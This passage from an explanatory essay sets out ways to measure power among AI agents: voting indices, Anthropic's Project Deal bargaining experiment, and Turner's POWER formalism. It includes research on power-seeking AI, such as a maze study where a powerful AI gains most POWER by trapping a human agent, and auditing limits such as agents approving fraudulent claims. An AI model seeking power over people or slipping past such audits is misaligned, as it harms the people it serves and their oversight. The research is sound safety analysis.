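The two voting indices count every coalition, including some that may never form. In *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, Pitz and Ferraz (2026) multiply each coalition's usual weight by κᵇ, where κ describes how well the coalition's members fit together and b determines how much this matters. If b is 0, or if all coalitions have the same κ, the result is the ordinary index.

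Pitz and Ferraz illustrate the method with the West German parliament elected in 1980. The conservatives had 226 seats, the Social Democrats 218 and the liberal FDP 53. Any two parties had a majority together, so the ordinary Shapley-Shubik index is 1/3 for each. Pitz and Ferraz set κ to 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between a coalition's most left-wing and most right-wing members on a ten-point scale. In 1982, the FDP moved towards the conservatives, which they represent as a shift from 5.5 to 6.5. With b set to 1, the Social Democrats' index falls from 0.285 to 0.218, although no seats changed hands. The FDP did change coalition partners that year, but Pitz and Ferraz chose the positions knowing this, so the example isn't a successful prediction.

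The same method applies to the insurer. Suppose agents 1 and 3 come from different suppliers and often fail to read each other's files. If κ is 0.1 for every coalition that includes both and 1 for all others, the Shapley-Shubik scores of agents 1, 2 and 3 change from 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67 to about 0.05, 0.36 and 0.59. Only agent 2 gains power, although its abilities have not changed.

Some agents might act only as a group. The Owen value, which Naudot and colleagues also cover, counts only the orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. If agents 1 and 2 belong to one supplier, the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 drop out. Agent 3 is pivotal in two of the remaining four and scores 1/2, while agents 1 and 2 score 1/4 each. The supplier's combined power rises from 1/3 to 1/2 because it can withdraw both agents that can assess photos.

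An auditor has to supply the groups or the values of κ, and Pitz and Ferraz acknowledge that their method doesn't explain where cohesion comes from. Test runs could show which combinations of software agents work well together, but not which ones would cooperate against their owner.

### Too many coalitions to count

A workflow with n agents has 2ⁿ possible coalitions, or about a million for 20 agents. Marino and colleagues measured running times for the football match with 6 to 20 players. Usability and the Gatekeeper index took about a second to compute for any number of players, while the time for the voting indices grew exponentially. If a calculation takes 20 seconds for 20 agents and each additional agent doubles the time, 40 agents would take about eight months. The researchers therefore consider the voting indices unsuitable for large real workflows.

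An auditor can estimate each agent's power without checking every coalition by drawing random orders in which the agents join and recording which agent is pivotal in each. With 10,000 orders, the estimate for an agent with a true index of 2/3 would be within about 0.01 of the correct value 95% of the time, however many agents there are. Sampling is less useful for finding an agent that is rarely pivotal but matters a great deal when it is. If an agent is pivotal in one order in 100,000, the sample would probably include no order in which it is pivotal.

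Another shortcut is to treat identical agents as interchangeable. A 2-5-3 football team has 1,024 possible coalitions, but if players in the same zone are interchangeable, only the number from each zone matters, which leaves 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 cases. Checking only the largest agents, as pivotal supplier tests do with power stations, wouldn't be safe, because an agent that does very little of the work can be the only one able to do one small step.

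Naudot and colleagues point out that treating a group of players as one also reduces the number of coalitions. But grouping players changes the game, so an auditor can't directly compare scores from different groupings.

### Gaps in the map

All four measures need a correct list of what each agent can do, and one missing entry can reverse the result. Suppose agent 2 also has access to the insurer's policy database, but the list omits this. Agent 2 can then settle a claim alone. The true Shapley-Shubik scores are 1/6 for agent 1, 2/3 for agent 2 and 1/6 for agent 3, so an auditor using the old list would watch the wrong agent.

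Activity logs might not reveal the mistake. If agent 3 has handled every policy check so far, the logs show that it can do them, but not whether other agents could do them too. Switching agent 3 off in a test copy of the workflow would be more informative, though agent 2 still might not use its access unless asked.

The list also covers only what agents can do within the workflow. Marino and colleagues call this operational power and leave institutional power, which comes from rules and authority, for later work. An agent that can change the other agents' permissions could score zero in the claims workflow even though it controls their scores.

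Another limitation is that the measures show which agents can help finish the work, but not which can spoil it. Marino and colleagues assume that agents act whenever they can. If every agent can do every step, removing one does no harm, but any of them could still approve a fraudulent claim. Adding capable agents makes the team less dependent on each one but gives more agents the opportunity to do damage.

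A team can fail even if it has a capable agent for every step, contrary to another of the model's assumptions. In one of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, an invoice calculation with eight steps, teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine out of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten, always because the agents responsible for the last two steps didn't agree on when to round the figures, even though they discussed rounding every time.

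## A marketplace where some people had stronger agents

Removing an agent from a workflow shows whether the work depends on it. But someone whose agent bargains for them may worry about how much better another agent would have done. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment on this with real goods. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office, and in some markets the employees were randomly assigned a stronger or weaker model.

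### Four copies of one market

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had a budget of $100, and the agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging service, without consulting their owners.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, and all its agents ran on Opus. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had answered a survey about all four.

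| Opus compared with Haiku | Difference | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.8 to 3.3 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.2 lower to 13.5 higher |
| Price of an item that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | $0.90 to $6.40 higher |
| Price when Opus sells, whoever buys | $2.68 higher | $0.30 to $5.10 higher |
| Price when Opus buys, whoever sells | $2.45 lower | $0.50 to $4.40 lower |

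The ranges follow roughly from the p-values that Anthropic reports.

The number of deals is the strongest result. People in the real market took part in 5.4 deals each on average, so two more deals is a large advantage. The estimated price differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but the true differences could be close to zero. In Anthropic's most striking example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38, a gap about seven times the average.

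Another of Anthropic's figures probably overstates the effect of the buyer's model. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, but those averages cover different goods. In the comparison that accounts for this, the estimated effect is $2.45, less than half of the gap.

### What the participants noticed

Twenty-eight survey respondents had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them, and 11 preferred Haiku's results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where either end meant that the deal was unfair to one side.

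Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise that they are worse off. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they were worse off. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The fairness scale may also miss a difference. If its two ends represent the buyer and the seller, an agent that gets slightly better deals in both roles will still average about 4. Real customers would have less information than these participants, though, because the survey showed participants all four outcomes side by side.

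### Changing the agent and nothing else

If people had chosen their own models, those with the best goods or the keenest interest in money might have picked Opus, and nobody could have separated the model's effect from theirs. Random assignment removes that link. Anthropic also compared each person, or each item, with itself in another market, so the goods, the owner and the instructions stayed the same. What remains is a direct measure of bargaining power:

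payoff with the stronger agent − payoff with the weaker agent,

for the same owner in the same kind of market. Unlike indices based on being pivotal, this needs no list of possible coalitions. Nor does it assume that the most influential agent earns the most, which was false of the price leaders in Lee's markets.

Anthropic's test of bargaining style lacked the advantage of random assignment, because participants chose the style themselves. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for that difference, Anthropic found no significant effect of the instruction. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less.

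Even with random assignment, the price results need some caution because they cover only goods that sold, and the agents influenced which goods sold. Anthropic warns that the figures may overstate Opus's effect on prices if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

The advantage of a stronger agent also depends on which agents other people have. Suppose two people want the same snowboard. If their agents are equally good, each person gets it half of the time, and if only one has Opus, that person always gets it. Switching to Opus therefore raises a person's chance of getting the snowboard by 50 percentage points, whichever model the rival has. If both switch, each still gets it half of the time, so neither gains anything.

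### Power used and power held

One participant told Claude that it was important to seem nice to colleagues and "not a haggler". An Opus agent with those instructions might get no better a price than Haiku, although it could have bargained harder if its owner had wanted. Replacing the agent measures only the power it used in one setting, not what it could have done with other instructions or against tougher opponents. Anthropic says it didn't make this market especially competitive.

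Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from what an agent could do. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and their measure, POWER in capitals, is the average best payoff an agent could attain over many possible goals. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, give a simplified version:

POWER = E[ maxₐ r(a) ].

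Here r scores each action a by how well it serves one goal, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of goals. Suppose each option's score is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with one option then has a POWER of 1/2, an agent with two has 2/3, and an agent with nine has 9/10, even if it never uses most of them.

The original definition covers agents that act over many steps:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ].

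V* is the highest total reward the agent can collect from its current state s, with the reward at each later step multiplied by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

By this definition, Opus and Haiku have the same POWER if they bargain for the same person against the same opponents. Both can send any message, and the formula assumes that the agent picks the best one. So POWER describes the position, while Anthropic's experiment measured the skill of whoever occupied it. (Turner and colleagues relax the assumption of perfect choices in an appendix.)

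### A rival that takes the bike

A bargaining position also depends on what the other agents do. In Stavrianos and Turner's extension, each agent i has a goal tᵢ, drawn at random, and all agents act once, at the same time. Agent i's POWER is

POWER(i, σ) = E[ max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ],

where σ₋ᵢ is the other agents' strategies and fᵢ is the payoff that agent i can expect from action aᵢ against them.

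Suppose a market has one bike and one snowboard. Agent A asks for one of them. Agent B either waits or asks for the bike, and if both ask for the bike, B gets it. A's owner is equally likely to want either item. The one they want is worth 10 points to A, and the other is worth 2.

| A's goal | A asks for | B waits | B asks for the bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | Bike | 10 | 0 |
| Bike | Snowboard | 2 | 2 |
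| Snowboard | Bike | 2 | 0 |
| Snowboard | Snowboard | 10 | 10 |

If B always waits, A can get 10 points whatever its goal, so its POWER is 10. If B always asks for the bike, A can get only 2 points when its owner wants the bike and still 10 otherwise, so its POWER falls to (2 + 10)/2 = 6. If B tosses a coin, A should still ask for the bike when its owner wants it, for an average of 5 points, and its POWER is (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5. A's abilities, goals and choices are the same in all three cases.

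A's earnings might not show the change. If A always asks for the snowboard, it earns 6 points on average whether B waits or takes the bike. A's regret is the gap between its POWER and its earnings, which is 4 when B waits and zero when B takes the bike.

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER for two agents with unrelated goals in a small maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. With the human agent's position fixed, its POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where the AI had more options. When the agents could not share a cell, the order reversed. The human agent's POWER was 0.640 with the AI in the corridor and 0.651 with the AI at the junction, because the AI in the corridor now blocked its path. In a version with agents that planned further ahead, the AI had the most POWER where it could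 trap the human agent in a dead end.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same number c whatever their goals and actions. Stavrianos and Turner prove that the players' POWER adds up to at least c in such a game. The sum is exactly c only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which each player plays its best response for every goal it might have.

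In a simple game, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins €1 if the coins match, and the second wins €1 if they differ, so c is 1. If both always show heads, the first player already wins €1, and the second could win €1 by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect to win more than €0.50, so each has a POWER of 0.5 and the total is 1.

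A player's best response earns at least as much as its actual strategy, and the actual payoffs add up to c, so the players' best-response payoffs add up to at least c. Any excess is the players' combined regret. Stavrianos and Turner take this as a sign that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at using their opportunities.

In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER is then highest when everyone plays badly, which is an odd property for a measure of power. Turner replied that agents who play better leave their opponents fewer mistakes to exploit. Both points are right, but the total is easy to misread. Each player's POWER is calculated with the other's strategy held fixed, so the total can be more than the players could collect together. In the coin game, they can never collect €2 between them.

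The theorem doesn't cover a market like Anthropic's, because the players' total gain isn't constant. Suppose a bike is worth $30 to its seller and $80 to a buyer. Any price in between splits a gain of $50, so a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other, but if the talks fail, the gain is zero. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, looks for a general link between how far players' interests conflict and how scarce POWER is, and leaves the question open.

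Simulations show that one person can lose power even outside a constant-sum game. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained AI assistants to increase one person's control over a shared environment and found that this could significantly reduce another person's control.

### POWER for a coalition

Stavrianos and Turner define POWER only for single agents, but a coalition C can be treated as one player that chooses all its members' actions:

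POWER(C, σ) = E[ max over a_C of f_C(t_C, a_C, σ₋C) ],

where f_C is the members' combined expected payoff. This can be more or less than the sum of the members' separate scores. If two agents must both approve a refund worth 10 points to them and both currently refuse, each has a POWER of zero and the pair has 10. In the coin game, two players who always show heads have a POWER of 1 each, but as a coalition they also have only 1.

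The maximum also depends on what the members can tell each other. Suppose one agent knows whether the owner wants the bike or the snowboard, but only the other can buy, and the right purchase earns the pair 1 point. Their POWER is 1 if they can exchange messages and 1/2 if they can't, because the buyer then has to guess. A calculation for agents that coordinate tacitly should therefore allow only plans in which each member acts only on what it knows itself.

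### Which goals to count

An auditor has to choose the distribution of goals, and that choice can greatly change the measured POWER. If A's owner wants the bike 90% of the time, A's POWER falls from 10 to 2.8 when B takes it. If the owner wants it 10% of the time, A's POWER falls only to 9.2. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an extreme case. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, an agent that has been shut down has the highest possible POWER.

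If one position offers a copy of every option available in another, plus more, the first has at least as much POWER as the second under most distributions of goals. This helps rank some positions, but it doesn't measure how much stronger one is, and many pairs of positions can't be compared this way.

Payoffs also need a common scale before anyone can compare two agents. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) avoids this by using the probability C(g) that a person can reach each goal g. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives the resulting formula, which it credits to Heitzig and Potham:

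I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all goals.

With ζ above 1, one certain goal counts for more than two goals with a 50% chance each. In the bike example, A can reach both goals if B waits, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit, but only one if B takes the bike, which gives 0 bits. Adding impossible goals doesn't change these figures, but someone still has to decide what counts as a separate goal, and that choice can change them. If the snowboard came in two colours and each counted as a separate goal, the figures would be 1.58 bits and 1 bit.

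Turner has since added a different warning to a copy of Stavrianos's post, saying that it is a mistake to treat reward functions as an AI's goals. Rewards in training shape a model's behaviour, but the model doesn't necessarily come to aim for them. This weakens predictions about what trained models will seek, but it matters less for measuring power, where the rewards only score what an agent could bring about.

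### Opponents that adapt

Measuring POWER also requires a forecast of how the other agents will behave. Turner first considered defining an agent's power as its ability to get its way even if everyone else did their best to stop it. In the bike example, A would then score 6 even if B never wanted the bike. Using B's actual strategy is more realistic, but requires knowing that strategy. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) notes that an AI system estimating a person's power uses its own beliefs about how other people will act, which may differ from that person's beliefs.

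The forecast is hardest when the other agents learn. In Lee's market, a one-shot calculation would measure a firm's POWER as the most it could earn in one period by undercutting a cartel, ignoring any price war that followed. A definition for repeated games could include such responses, but only if the auditor knew how rivals would react to prices they had never faced.

Harris and Suo avoid this problem by having the agents learn in turn. The human agent learns first, in a fixed environment, and then stops. The AI then learns to do its best against the human agent's fixed behaviour. This suits their assumption that a powerful AI learns much faster than people do. But the human agent's score then reflects behaviour it can't revise, rather than the best it could do against the AI. The setup also doesn't fit two bargaining agents that both update after every deal, because neither agent's behaviour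 stays fixed while the other learns.

The definition also doesn't cover the power to commit first. Turner gives the example of two drivers heading straight for each other, where one tears off the steering wheel, so the other has to swerve. The first driver wins by giving up options, although having more options usually raises POWER.
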